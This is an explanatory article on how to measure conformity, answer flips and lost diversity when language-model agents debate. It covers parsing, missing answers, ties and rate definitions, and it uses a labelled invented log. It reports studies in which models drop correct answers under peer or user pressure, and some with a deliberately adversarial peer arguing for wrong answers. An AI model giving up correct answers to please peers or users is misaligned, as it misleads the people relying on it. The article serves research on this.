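# Measuring conformity, answer flips and loss of diversity in discussions among language models

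## What happens in a multi-agent discussion and what can be measured

In a multi-agent discussion, several large language models, the text-generating programs behind products such as ChatGPT, answer the same question. Each model first answers alone, then receives the other models' answers and answers again. Researchers adopted this method to raise accuracy and mostly call it multi-agent debate, though the models usually have no opposing sides to defend. Over a few rounds the answers tend to converge, sometimes on the right answer and sometimes on a wrong one. Counting how many models agree at the end is not enough to measure what happened, because the same final agreement can have quite different causes.

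### The standard protocol

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure that later experiments commonly follow. Several copies of a model each write a solution to the same question independently. The program running the experiment then pastes each solution into the other copies' prompts and asks them to use these solutions as additional advice and give an updated answer. It repeats this for a few rounds. If the copies still disagree at the end, the majority answer becomes the group's answer, according to the conference version of the paper (Du, Li and colleagues, 2024). The main experiments used three copies of GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, and two rounds of debate. On short arithmetic problems, a single copy got 67.0% right and the group got 81.8%.

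An *agent* is one running instance of a language model taking part in the discussion. Its *peers* are the other agents whose answers or reasoning appear in its prompt. An agent "sees" a peer only in the sense that the peer's text is part of the input from which the model generates its next reply.

A *round* is one pass in which every agent answers. Most recent work, including *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025), labels the solo answers Round 0 and the first answers written after seeing peers Round 1. Du and colleagues label the solo answers "Round 1", so comparisons between papers can easily be off by one round.

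Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, write the procedure compactly. For a question $x$, with $y_{i,t}$ for the answer of agent $i$ in round $t$:

$$y_{i,0} \sim f_i(x), \qquad y_{i,t} = \mathcal{D}\big(x;\ \{y_{j,t-1} : j \in \mathcal{N}(i)\}\big), \qquad y_T = \mathcal{V}(y_{1,T},\dots,y_{N,T})$$

The first expression is agent $i$'s solo answer, drawn at random from the replies it might give. In the second, $\mathcal{D}$ is one round of discussion, and $\mathcal{N}(i)$ is the set of agents, including $i$ itself, whose previous answers agent $i$ receives. The third is the result of the vote $\mathcal{V}$ among all $N$ agents after the last round $T$, typically the most frequent answer.

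The subscript $t-1$ matters for measurement because it means that all agents update in parallel. An answer in Round 2 can depend on what peers wrote in Round 1 or earlier, but not on what they are writing in Round 2. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) instead lets agents reply in turn order by default. The last agent to speak may then have already read the others' newest answers, so you can't tell from the round number alone who could have influenced whom. The set $\mathcal{N}(i)$ also varies between designs. It contains everyone in a fully connected discussion, but in a sparse one each agent receives only some of the others' replies, and a peer outside the set cannot have influenced that agent directly.

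Experiments also differ in what agents receive from their peers. A *stance* is an agent's answer without its reasoning. *Herd Behavior* (2025) uses prompts with and without reasoning. One states only which answer Agent A thinks is right, and the other adds "because" and a reason. An agent that changes its answer after seeing only stances has seen its peers' answers but none of their arguments.

A *flip* is a change in one agent's extracted answer between two stated readings. Agents reply in sentences or paragraphs, so a scoring program has to extract the answer from each reply. The readings have to be stated because the number of flips depends on which ones are compared. In a worked example from Du and colleagues, two agents work out how many gems are in a treasure chest. Alone, the first answers 225 and the second answers 595, which is correct. The first agent changes its answer to 560 after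 one exchange and to 595 after another. Reading every round gives two flips for that agent, while reading only its first and last answers gives one.

*Majority* can mean different things. Kaesberg and colleagues compare several rules, including simple voting, where the answer with the most votes wins, and consensus rules that require more than 50% of the agents, more than 66%, or all of them. If five agents split two, one, one and one, simple voting produces a winner but the 50% rule does not. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2026) breaks ties alphabetically, which is unrelated to the quality of the answers but gives the same result every time.

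Copies of one model can start a discussion with different answers because their replies are partly random. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the software then picks a token and repeats the process. *Sampling temperature* controls how random this choice is. Near zero, the most probable token is nearly always picked, and at higher settings less probable ones are picked more often. For the same reason, an agent asked the same question twice may change its answer even if no peer has intervened.

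### An invented log

The log below is a made-up example. Five agents, A to E, answer two multiple-choice questions, and after each round every agent receives the other four agents' replies. The correct answer is P for Question 1 and S for Question 2.

| Question | Round | A | B | C | D | E | Majority answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct: P) | 0 | P | P | P | Q | R | P, correct |
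| 1 | 1 | P | Q | P | Q | Q | Q, wrong |
| 1 | 2 | Q | Q | P | Q | Q | Q, wrong |
| 1 | 3 | Q | Q | Q | Q | Q | Q, wrong |
| 2 (correct: S) | 0 | T | S | T | S | T | T, wrong |
| 2 | 1 | S | S | T | S | T | S, correct |
| 2 | 2 | S | S | S | S | T | S, correct |
| 2 | 3 | S | S | S | S | T | S, correct |

In every row, at least three of the five agents agree, so "most votes" and "more than half" give the same answer and there are no ties. On Question 1, all five agents end with a wrong answer that only D gave at the start. On Question 2, a minority of agents give the correct answer at the start and four of the five give it at the end, while E answers T throughout.

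### Conformity as a change toward peers

Conformity is a term from social psychology. In a 2004 review of research on social influence, Cialdini and Goldstein define it as changing one's behaviour to match the responses of others. They distinguish between conforming to be accurate and conforming to win approval. In the best-known experiment, reported in Asch's *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), 123 subjects accepted a group's plainly wrong judgment of a line's length in 36.8% of selections. People matching such lines ordinarily err less than 1% of the time.

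For language models, only the behavioural half of the definition of conformity is needed: an agent changes its answer to one that a peer gave. Logs show these changes, and counting them doesn't require assuming that the model wants approval or feels pressure. A change isn't necessarily a mistake, since moving toward a peer who is right corrects an error. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) distinguishes conformity from *sycophancy*, in which a model goes along with the stated view of the person prompting it. In the conformity setting, the peers merely agree with one another.

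A flip "toward peers" could mean a switch to the majority's answer or to any peer's answer. In Round 1 of Question 1, agent B switched from P to Q when two of its four peers had answered P, one Q and one R. It adopted a peer's answer but moved away from the most common one. E's flip from R to Q is a clearer case, because three of its four peers had answered P. Both flips count as conformity only if adopting any peer's answer is enough. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this broader definition, which seems to suit free discussion better, because one agent with a persuasive argument may move the others without a majority. The gem-counting agent's first flip, from 225 to 560, doesn't count as conformity under either definition, since no other agent had answered 560.

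Some experiments script the peers instead of using free discussion. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) had six scripted agents give the same wrong answer before the tested model replied. Their conformity rate is the share of questions that the model answered correctly alone and wrongly after the script. It was 24.4% for GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. Scripting fixes exactly what the tested model sees, whereas in a free discussion the peers have already replied to the tested model by Round 2, so each influences the other. But the rate counts any wrong answer, including one that no scripted agent gave, so it doesn't quite measure movement toward peers.

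### Four questions to keep apart

A discussion among agents raises four separate questions: whether answers changed, whether peers caused the changes, whether the diversity of answers fell, and whether the group decided better. If we know only that the agents disagreed in Round 0 and agreed in Round 3, we can't conclude that they persuaded one another or reached a better answer.

Whether answers changed is easy to measure. In the invented log, six of the ten answers differ between Round 0 and Round 3. This count is of little use alone because it leaves out the direction of the changes. Li and colleagues ran discussions among three copies of the same model and found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B revised their answers at nearly the same rate, 0.705 and 0.726 respectively. But the Llama groups lost 8.46% of their initially correct majorities, while the Sonnet groups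 lost 2.15%.

We can't tell from the log alone whether peers caused the six changes. Finding out requires a *no-peer control*, a comparison run in which the same agents answer again without seeing their peers' responses. Hao and colleagues ran one with five GPT-4o agents on 1,040 questions where the agents had disagreed in Round 0, giving 5,200 agent-question pairs. The answer changed in 50.56% of pairs when agents saw their peers' answers and reasoning, and in 36.98% when they reconsidered alone. Attributing every change to peer influence would therefore have greatly overstated that influence, at least for this model on these questions.

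Diversity is a property of the whole group, and the number of flips doesn't determine how much it falls. Two agents who swap answers produce two flips but leave the group's diversity unchanged. In the log, Question 1 goes from three different answers to one. Question 2 has two different answers at both the start and the end, but the split goes from three against two to four against one, so counting only distinct answers would miss the loss of diversity. Less diversity also doesn't mean more accuracy. Du and colleagues found that their debates typically converged on a single answer that was not necessarily correct, and that the models then confidently affirmed it.

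Whether the group decided better depends first on what it is compared with. Choi and colleagues ran five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on seven benchmarks. One copy alone averaged 72.05%, the best debate set-up averaged 73.77%, and a plain vote over the Round 0 answers, with no discussion, averaged 76.91%. Du and colleagues found the opposite on arithmetic, with 81.8% for debate against 75.0% for a vote, so the result evidently varies across models and tasks. Wynn and colleagues, who also mixed stronger and weaker models, found that on a benchmark of common-sense questions the majority vote became less accurate after debate in all ten groups, by between 0.8 and 8.0 percentage points.

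Better individual answers don't guarantee a better group answer. In the experiment by Hao and colleagues, 45.87% of individual answers to the disputed questions were correct after full discussion, compared with 42.17% after solitary reconsideration. Yet the majority vote was right on 77.35% of the full set of 4,900 questions in both conditions. An extra correct answer helps the group only if it changes the result of the vote, and a newly wrong answer may change the vote on another question from right to wrong.

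In the invented log, the majority is right on one of the two questions in both Round 0 and Round 3. Accuracy stays the same even though the majority switches from right to wrong on Question 1 and from wrong to right on Question 2. The same pattern occurs in real discussions. Li and colleagues ran three copies of the model GLM-4.6 on 200 questions, and majority accuracy went from 76.0% to 75.5%, a net change of one question. But eleven majorities had changed, six from correct to wrong and five from wrong to correct.

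## Extracting one answer from each message

The invented log shows one letter per agent and round, as if the scoring program had read every reply correctly. With real replies the program makes errors, and these affect every later measure, because flips, majorities and diversity are all calculated from the extracted answers.

Suppose that in Round 3 on Question 2, Agent D, whose answer had been S from the start, wrote only that it agreed with the others. Agent E argued for T again, but the length limit cut off its reply just after it mentioned that the four peers chose S. The log records S for D and T for E, but a scoring program could easily get both wrong.

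### From a reply to a letter

Extraction starts with the prompt. Li and colleagues require every reply to end with "Final Answer:" and the letter of an option. Their parser, the part of the scoring program that finds the answer, then tries four rules in order and stops at the first one that yields a valid letter:

1. the required final-answer line
2. looser wording such as "answer is X", "answer: X" or "choose X"
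3. an option letter standing alone in the last lines
4. the last valid option letter anywhere in the text

If all four fail, the parser records no answer.

The first rule extracts an answer from most replies. *ABCD* (2026) reports that for the majority of models, an explicit "answer is" pattern matched more than 95% of replies on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with up to ten options. Errors come mainly from the remaining replies, especially when the "last valid letter" rule is used. Agents in a discussion quote one another's answers, so the last letter in a reply may be a peer's answer. The rule returns S for E's unfinished reply. The log would then show that E had joined the majority and all five agents agreed, although E argued for T to the end. When the options run from A to J, a search for a single capital letter also matches the English word "I".

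*ABCD* searches for the full text of an option instead of the last letter, and picks an answer at random if nothing matches. That may be tolerable for measuring average accuracy, but in a discussion log with ten options, a random pick differs from the agent's previous answer nine times out of ten and is then counted as a flip.

*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) uses an extractor that labels each reply as parsed, ambiguous (more than one answer) or unparsed. The paper also describes a follow-up prompt for unparsed replies, which tells the model that its answer was unreadable and asks for the letter alone. Answers recovered this way come from a new reply that the model's peers never saw during the discussion, so a log should mark them.

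### Numbers, free text and model judges

Numerical answers need an equivalence check, or an agent that writes 595 in one round and 595.0 in the next will count as having flipped. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) examines a widely used script for a multilingual set of arithmetic problems. The script takes the last number after a fixed phrase, treats the point as a decimal sign and drops the zeros after it, so it would convert a German "1.000", which means one thousand, to 1.

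Free-text answers are harder to compare. Becker and colleagues count a reply to an open factual question as correct if it contains the reference answer or a listed alias. This is enough to measure accuracy but not to detect flips, because two wrong replies may name the same thing in different words or two different things. To distinguish these cases, the program has to compare the replies with each other, not just with the correct answer.

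Many researchers now use a second language model, called a *judge*, to extract answers. In *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), the technical report on a European language model, judges' scores correlated above 96% with human scoring, far better than regular expressions (fixed text patterns) did. On one benchmark, regular expressions reversed the ranking of two models, apparently because each model formats its answers differently. In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), one model had 101 failures on questions about Indian financial regulation under strict scoring, but only 8 remained after a judge reviewed them.

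However, a judge that reviews only the failures can only raise the score. Likewise, reviewing only the apparent flips can only reduce their number. A judge also makes errors, which can produce false flips just as a parser's errors do.

### How misreadings become false flips

A flip compares two readings, so an error in either of them can create one. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the program misreads a reply, and assume for now that errors are independent. For an agent that kept its answer, the probability of at least one misreading is

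$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^2 = 1-0.97^2 \approx 0.059 \quad \text{for } \varepsilon = 0.03.$$

So an error rate of 3% per reading makes about 5.9% of unchanged answers look changed. (Sometimes both readings are wrong in the same way and cancel out, but this lowers the figure by less than 0.1 points.)

False flips distort the results more when real changes are rare. Suppose agents really change 10 answers in 100. The 90 unchanged answers add about five false flips, so roughly a third of the 15 apparent flips are extraction errors. Counting flips between every pair of consecutive rounds adds more false flips, because one misreading in a middle round produces two, one away from the real answer and one back to it. Over the four readings from Round 0 to Round 3, 11.5% of agents that never changed their answer would have at least one misreading.

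Extraction errors also produce false flips in a no-peer control, so subtracting the control's flip rate removes them if the error rate is the same in both runs. That assumption is risky because replies written after seeing peers tend to mention the peers' letters, which gives a "last valid letter" rule more chances to pick the wrong letter.

### Why failures are not random

Real extraction failures cluster in particular models, questions and rounds. Li and colleagues published an audit of their parser, with these counts of replies from which it extracted nothing:

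| Model | Type of reply | Replies | No answer extracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | discussion | 3,000 | 264 (8.8%) |
| Gemma 4 31B | after a counterargument | 14,400 | 864 (6.0%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | after a counterargument | 14,400 | 677 (4.7%) |
| Qwen3.5-4B | after a counterargument | 14,320 | 576 (4.0%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | discussion | 3,000 | 15 (0.5%) |

A common cause of missing answers is long reasoning that hits the limit on reply length. Li and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini on 200 questions at three levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it answers. The share of missing answers was 0% at low effort, 2.5% at medium and 7.6% at high. Differences between the low-effort and high-effort results may therefore be partly due to missing answers.

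The missing answers also tend to come from the same questions each time. Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, instructed Gemini 2.5 Flash to argue for wrong answers to hard mathematics problems. In Round 0, 189 of its 786 replies (24.0%) contained no readable answer, and all 189 had reached the token limit. About half gave the intended answer in the text but not in the required box. Of the 66 problems that had no readable answer in at least one run, 61 had none in all three, so averaging over repeated runs would not have corrected for the missing answers.

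A low count of missing answers can be misleading. The last row of the table shows only 15 missing answers in 3,000 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is one of four Qwen models that Li and colleagues ran with visible reasoning switched on and, judging by the length of the replies, a limit of 1,024 tokens. Most replies from these four models stopped before stating a final answer, but the parser still returned a letter nearly every time because its fallback rule picked one from the unfinished reasoning. In these runs, 129 correct majorities appeared to turn wrong, compared with 22 in a rerun with the reasoning switched off. The rerun also changed how the models worked, so some of the drop may not be an extraction effect.

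Li and colleagues measured the overall effect of the "last valid letter" fallback by removing it and rescoring 1,620 debates. Without it, the parser could determine both the initial and the final majority in only 957 debates. The outcome label changed in 55 of those (5.7%), for example from "stayed correct" to "went from correct to wrong". This figure probably understates the fallback's influence on the whole set, because the 663 debates left without a label come mostly from long Qwen replies, where the parser relied on the fallback most.

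Extraction can also fail often in intermediate rounds. In some debates run by Becker and colleagues, the extractor failed on 13.6% to 19.2% of the turn-by-turn answers from GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, because agents often stated no final answer in the middle of a discussion. The failure rate was about 19% to 26% for GLM-4.7-Flash but never exceeded 1.5% for Llama-3.3-70B. The prompt probably contributes, because an agent that accepts the current solution is supposed to reply with the tag "[AGREE]", which it can do without naming an option. At the final vote in the same three-agent debates, extraction failed for only 5.3% to 5.7% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers. Counting flips from round to round would therefore mean using much worse data than comparing final votes.

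Reply format can also drift between conditions. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026), a study of models that receive or write compressed language, found models that seemed to become more accurate on science questions when their replies got shorter. Among these models, the parser had found an answer in 49% to 85% of the ordinary replies and in 81% to 97% of the compressed ones, so part of the gain was simply better extraction. A similar artefact could arise in a discussion if agents copy a peer's layout or write shorter replies in later rounds. (A required format can also change the answer itself, which is a separate problem from misreading it.)

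### Missing answers and ties

When the parser finds no answer in a reply, the researcher has to decide how to count that reply. Suppose the parser has no fallback and extracts nothing from D's and E's Round 3 replies to Question 2, although neither agent changed its answer. The table shows the total number of flips between Round 0 and Round 3 and the total number of initially correct answers that disappeared, over both questions.

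| How the two missing answers count | Flips | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| True values | 6 of 10 | 3 of 5 |
| Unchanged | 6 of 10 | 3 of 5 |
| Excluded | 6 of 8 | 3 of 4 |
| Wrong | 7 of 10 | 4 of 5 |
| Flip | 8 of 10 | 4 of 5 |

Counting unreadable answers as unchanged gives the right result here only because neither agent had changed its answer. In general, this choice biases the measured rate of change downward. Li and colleagues use it in a test where a single model answers, receives a counterargument and answers again. DeepSeek V4 Pro was recorded as changing its answer in 4.0% of these trials under the standard prompt, but 62% of its second answers were unreadable, so the true rate could be anywhere from 4% to about 66%.

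Counting missing answers as wrong is common when measuring accuracy, and Becker and colleagues do so throughout. When measuring flips, however, this rule records a harmful flip if an agent that was right gives an unreadable reply, but no change if the agent was already wrong. It can also record a false correction when a right answer follows an unreadable one, because the agent may have been right from the start. DeepSeek V4 Flash had no readable initial majority on 40 of 198 difficult science questions. Li and colleagues count these 40 among the 87 initially wrong majorities, so some of the 47 apparent corrections may be questions on which the group's initial answers were right but unreadable.

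Unreadable answers can also distort comparisons between decision rules. Becker and colleagues found that GLM-4.7-Flash groups did at least as well under consensus as under voting in every configuration of one set of experiments. They attribute this to the fact that an unreadable final answer is a lost vote, whereas their consensus rule needs only the last speaker's answer.

Excluding messages with no readable answer avoids inventing one. Nilayam and colleagues drop every pair of readings in which either one is missing. But if most failed readings come from long reasoning on hard questions, the remaining pairs come mostly from easier questions, and the rate describes those rather than the full set.

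Missing answers also create ties, because when one of three agents' answers is unreadable, the other two may disagree. In the debates that Li and colleagues rescored, 321 of 3,240 majority votes (9.9%) were ties, which their program broke alphabetically, and 290 of the 1,620 debates had a tie at the start, at the end or both. In a separate set of three groups that mixed different models, discussion produced net gains of 14, 6 and 0 correct majorities in 200 questions when ties were broken alphabetically, and 22, 8 and 7 when ties counted as wrong. Discussion tends to resolve ties, so if an initial tie is scored as wrong, settling on the right answer counts as a correction.

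A fairer option is to give a tie among $k$ answers a score of $1/k$ if it includes the correct one, which is the expected score from breaking the tie at random. In twelve settings, Li and colleagues compared agents that revised alone with agents that saw their peers' answers. The agents that revised alone were 1.44 to 4.81 points less accurate when ties counted as wrong. With fractional credit, they ranged from 1.62 points less accurate to 0.38 points more accurate, so most of the apparent advantage of seeing peers came from the treatment of ties.

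### Checking the extraction

Saving the complete text of every reply, along with its token count, the reason it ended and the parsing rule that produced the answer, lets anyone rescore the discussion later without running the models again. The rule is worth recording because an answer from the required final line is more trustworthy than one from a fallback rule, as the Qwen runs showed.

The next step is to report failures separately for each model, round and condition. An overall rate of 4% could mean 4% everywhere or 0% in the control and 8% with peers, and only the first is fairly harmless. It also helps to set a limit on failures in advance. *CAVEWOMAN* does not report accuracy gains where the parser found an answer in fewer than 95% of the uncompressed replies, and Li and colleagues allow at most 2% missing answers under the strict standard in their later experiments.

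The next step is to rescore under the worst case. With $F$ observed flips and $M$ missing pairs out of $N$ pairs, the flip rate lies between $F/N$ and $(F+M)/N$, provided the readable answers were extracted correctly. In a comparison of two conditions, the missing answers in both should be scored in whichever way weakens the conclusion.

Counts published by Nilayam and colleagues can be used to test how much missing answers could affect a real result. Two Llama-3.1-70B agents discussed 262 hard mathematics problems with a third agent, which either tried to answer correctly (the honest peer) or argued for a wrong answer (the adversarial peer). Three runs give 1,572 pairs of answers from the two Llama agents before and after the first exchange. Only 1,397 pairs were readable with the honest peer and 1,333 with the adversarial one, so 11% and 15% were missing. In each condition 589 answers changed,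 and 35% of the changed answers were wrong afterwards with the honest peer, against 90% with the adversarial one. If every missing pair with the honest peer were a change to a wrong answer, and every missing pair with the adversarial peer were a change to the correct one, the shares of changed answers that were wrong would be 50% and 64%. The gap is much smaller, but the share is still higher with the adversarial peer, so missing answers alone can't explain the result.

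Worst-case rescoring does not correct answers that the program extracted wrongly. For those, researchers can rescore without the fallback rules and have a person read a sample. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) checked 500 replies by hand and found that its parser succeeded on 98.7%. For discussions, sampling apparent flips is more efficient because extraction errors are more common among them. With the 3% error rate and 10% real changes assumed earlier, about 35 of 100 apparent flips would be false, whereas 100 randomly chosen replies would contain about three errors. The sample should also include some apparently unchanged answers, since an extraction error can hide a real flip. The reader shouldn't know what the parser extracted. Even if 100 checked flips are all real, up to about 3% of apparent flips could still be false.

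## Counting flips by direction

Once the program has extracted an answer from every reply, each agent's first and last answers to a question form a pair. In the invented log, with Round 0 and Round 3 as the two readings, the ten pairs divide as follows:

| Round 0 answer | Same answer in Round 3 | Changed to the correct answer | Changed to a wrong answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | – | 3 | 5 |
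| Wrong | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| All | 4 | 2 | 4 | 10 |

In the three harmful flips, A, B and C leave P on Question 1. In the two corrective flips, A and C move from T to S on Question 2. The sixth change is E's move on Question 1 from R to Q, both wrong answers. Papers disagree about how to count such a change, and that choice alone can alter the results a lot.

### The basic rates

Write $a_0$ and $a_3$ for an agent's answers in Rounds 0 and 3, and $c$ for the correct answer. The rates of any flip, of harmful flips and of corrective flips are then

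$$P(a_3\neq a_0)=\tfrac{6}{10},\qquad P(a_3\neq c\mid a_0=c)=\tfrac{3}{5},\qquad P(a_3=c\mid a_0\neq c)=\tfrac{2}{5}.$$

The vertical bar means "given that", and the condition after it sets the denominator. The harmful flip rate is a fraction of the five pairs in which the agent started right, since an agent must have a right answer to lose one. The corrective flip rate is a fraction of the five pairs in which the agent started wrong.

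These conditional rates go back to the FlipFlop experiment, which Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues described in *Are You Sure?* (2023). A model answered a classification question, a simulated user rather than a peer challenged it with a phrase such as "Are you sure?", and the model either confirmed or changed its answer. Across 67,640 conversations with ten models, the models changed 46% of their answers on average, and accuracy fell by about 17 points. All ten models became less accurate, even though they all gave up wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones.

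GPT-4's results show how this can happen. It changed 10.4% of its right answers and 30.3% of its wrong ones, and its accuracy fell by 6.4 points. Averaged over the tasks, it had started with 88.4% right. Losing 10.4% of those costs about 9 points, while changing 30.3% of the few wrong answers could gain at most 3.5 points, even if every change had landed on the right answer. (These are averages over several tasks, so the sums are only approximate.)

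With $h$ for the harmful flip rate and $k$ for the corrective flip rate, accuracy after the discussion is

$$\text{Acc}_3=\text{Acc}_0\,(1-h)+(1-\text{Acc}_0)\,k.$$

In the log this gives $0.5\times0.4+0.5\times0.4=0.4$, so five right answers out of ten become four. Accuracy rises only if $k/h$ is greater than $\text{Acc}_0/(1-\text{Acc}_0)$. To improve, an agent that starts at 50% accuracy needs a corrective rate higher than its harmful rate, and an agent that starts at 80% needs a corrective rate more than four times its harmful rate. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024), which studies models that revise their own answers, calls $1-h$ the Confidence Level and $k$ the Critique Score.

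### Different names and different denominators

Papers use similar names for different rates. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, define the "harmful revision rate" as the share of initially correct answers that become wrong, which is 3/5 in the log. Nilayam and colleagues use almost the same name for the share of all changes that end in a wrong answer, which is 4/6. They write it $P(\mathrm{DM}\mid D{=}1)$, where $D=1$ means the agent changed its answer and DM means the new answer is wrong. The notation comes from an earlier paper by Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026), *Detection Without Correction*. Hu (2026), in *One Axis, No Brake*, measures the share of all changes that go from right to wrong, which is 3/6.

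| What the rate divides | In the log | Names |
|---|---|---|
| All changes ÷ all pairs | 6/10 | Any→Flip (Laban and colleagues); revision rate (Qu and colleagues); $P(D{=}1)$ (Nilayam and colleagues) |
| Correct to wrong ÷ initially correct | 3/5 | Correct→Flip (Laban and colleagues); harmful revision rate (Qu and colleagues); adversarial channel (Li and colleagues) |
| Wrong to correct ÷ initially wrong | 2/5 | beneficial revision rate (Qu and colleagues); corrective channel (Li and colleagues) |
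| Any change ÷ initially wrong | 3/5 | Wrong→Flip (Laban and colleagues) |
| Correct to wrong ÷ all changes | 3/6 | share of harmful revisions, as Hu defines them |
| All changes that end wrong ÷ all changes | 4/6 | $P(\mathrm{DM}\mid D{=}1)$, or harmful-revision rate (Nilayam and colleagues) |

Li and colleagues measure their two channels in the test where a single model receives a counterargument, so their values aren't directly comparable with rates from a discussion, although the formulas are the same.

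Most of the remaining differences concern changes from one wrong answer to another. Wrong→Flip includes these changes, so it equals the corrective flip rate only on tasks with two possible answers. Nilayam and colleagues classify E's move from R to Q as harmful, while Qu and colleagues classify it as neither harmful nor beneficial. Hu's formula classifies changes by the original answer alone, so it counts E's move as beneficial.

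Nilayam and colleagues report figures for three copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model discussing grade-school arithmetic problems. After the first exchange, the models had changed 38.1% of their answers, and 84.0% of the changes ended in a wrong answer. But accuracy fell by only one point, from 41.8% to 40.8%. Corrective flips made up 6.1% of all pairs, so a one-point fall means that flips from right to wrong made up about 7.1%. The remaining changes, 24.9% of all pairs, must have been from one wrong answer to another. Counting only abandoned right answers as harmful would therefore lower the harmful share of changes from 84% to about 19%.

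Wrong-to-wrong changes don't change individual accuracy, but they can lead agents with different wrong answers to agree on one. When six simulated peers all gave the same wrong answer, Qu and colleagues found that 56.8% of initially wrong answers switched to it. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) reports that live discussions that began with a wrong majority ended with the group unanimous on that wrong answer 76% of the time for both Qwen and Llama models, compared with 54% and 43%, respectively, when the agents didn't communicate. It therefore seems best to report wrong-to-wrong changes separately.

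### Which rounds to compare

The rates also depend on which two readings make a pair. Three choices are common, and they give quite different numbers for the same log:

| Readings compared | Any flip | Harmful | Corrective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 0 with Round 3 | 6/10 | 3/5 | 2/5 |
| Every round with the next | 6/30 | 3/15 | 2/15 |
| Round 0 with Round 1 only | 3/10 | 1/5 | 1/5 |

Round-to-round counting gives the same six flips as first-to-last counting, because no agent in the log changes its answer twice. But the flips are spread over thirty pairs, so the harmful flip rate drops from 60% to 20%. The meaning of "initially correct" also changes. In the second row, it includes A's answer to Question 2 from Round 1 onwards, although A started wrong.

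Counting flips from round to round and counting them from first answer to last can give different totals when an agent changes its answer more than once. An agent that goes from P to Q and back to P produces one harmful and one corrective flip from round to round, but none from first to last. First-to-last counting suits questions about the outcome of a discussion, while round-to-round counting is better for studying how the discussion reached it.

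Wynn and colleagues count answer changes from each round to the next and pool the counts. They found more changes from correct to wrong than from wrong to correct. They also report the rounds separately, and found that agents that had kept right answers in Round 1 were more likely to give them up in Round 2, which the pooled figure can't show. Nilayam and colleagues base their main comparisons on the first step alone, because every agent has then seen the same problem and the only new input is the peers' first replies, whereas later answers also depend on the agent's earlier revisions.

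### When the harmful share stays flat

A rate calculated as a share of all answer changes describes the mix of changes but not how many there were. In one experiment by Nilayam and colleagues, groups of three Llama-3.1-70B agents discussed hard mathematics problems. All three agents were honest in some groups, and one was adversarial in the others. The figures cover only the honest agents.

| Measure | All honest | One adversary |
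|---|---|---|
| Changes that ended in a wrong answer (Round 0 to 1) | 89.1% | 87.2% |
| Answers that changed (Round 0 to 1) | 21.8% | 38.5% |
| Initially correct problems lost by the final round | 13.6% | 30.8% |

Losses among initially correct problems more than doubled with the adversary, but the harmful share stayed near 88%, so the first row alone does not show the damage. Much of the difference arises because agents changed more of their answers when the adversary was present (middle row). Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of all answers that agents changed to a wrong one, which was about 19% without the adversary and about 34% with it.

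The ceiling effect proposed by Nilayam and colleagues can't fully explain the flat share. Nearly nine in ten changes already ended wrong without an adversary, so the share did have little room to rise. But when they ran GPT-4.1 on university-level science problems, the harmful share had plenty of room and rose only from 60.9% without an adversary to 64.4% with one, while losses rose from 0.4% to 7.3%. If harmful and corrective changes both become more frequent, the harmful share may hardly change, whether it starts at 60% or 90%.

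The harmful share also counts single agents over the first step, whereas the loss rate counts whole problems from the first round to the last. The loss rate covers only problems that every honest agent got right in Round 0, and it counts a problem as lost if at least one of those agents is wrong at the end. Damage in later rounds therefore raises the loss rate but not the harmful share. Because the harmful share includes wrong-to-wrong changes, it can be high even when agents began with few right answers.

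*Detection Without Correction* reports harmful shares between 53% and 94% across a larger set of models and benchmarks, while the rate at which agents changed their answers varied by more than a factor of ten. Two systems with the same harmful share could therefore produce very different numbers of harmful flips.

Restricting the denominator to disagreements can mislead in the opposite direction, by making the damage look too large. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models that judge answers in groups of three. When the agents disagreed at first, wrong arguments swayed a correct agent in 35% to 40% of cases. Yet the group's accuracy was less than a percentage point below the single model's, at 87.04% compared with 87.81%. If all three agents agreed at the start, the discussion ended immediately, so no right answer could be lost. Judging the overall damage therefore also requires the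 number of problems to which the 35% to 40% applies.

### The opportunity to be corrected

A peer can correct a wrong agent only if that peer holds the right answer. In the log, every wrong agent had correct peers in Round 0. D and E each had three on Question 1, and A, C and E each had two on Question 2. By Round 3 of Question 1, no agent still held P, so further rounds couldn't produce a corrective flip by copying a peer.

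In real groups, an agent that is wrong often has no correct peer from the start. In the October 2026 revision of their paper, Hao and colleagues call a GPT-4o agent stable if it kept its answer in the no-peer control. Of the 1,811 cases in which a stable agent was wrong, 891 (49.2%) had no correct peer, and only 205 (11.3%) had a majority of correct peers. Opportunities for harm were much more common. Every correct agent had at least one wrong peer, because all these questions had produced disagreement in Round 0.

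This imbalance can reverse a comparison of the two flip rates. After seeing only their peers' stances, 295 of the 1,466 stable correct agents (20.1%) adopted a wrong answer, and 349 of the 1,811 stable wrong agents (19.3%) adopted the correct one. But only 920 of the stable wrong agents had at least one correct peer. Among those, the rate was 37.9%, nearly twice the rate for correct agents.

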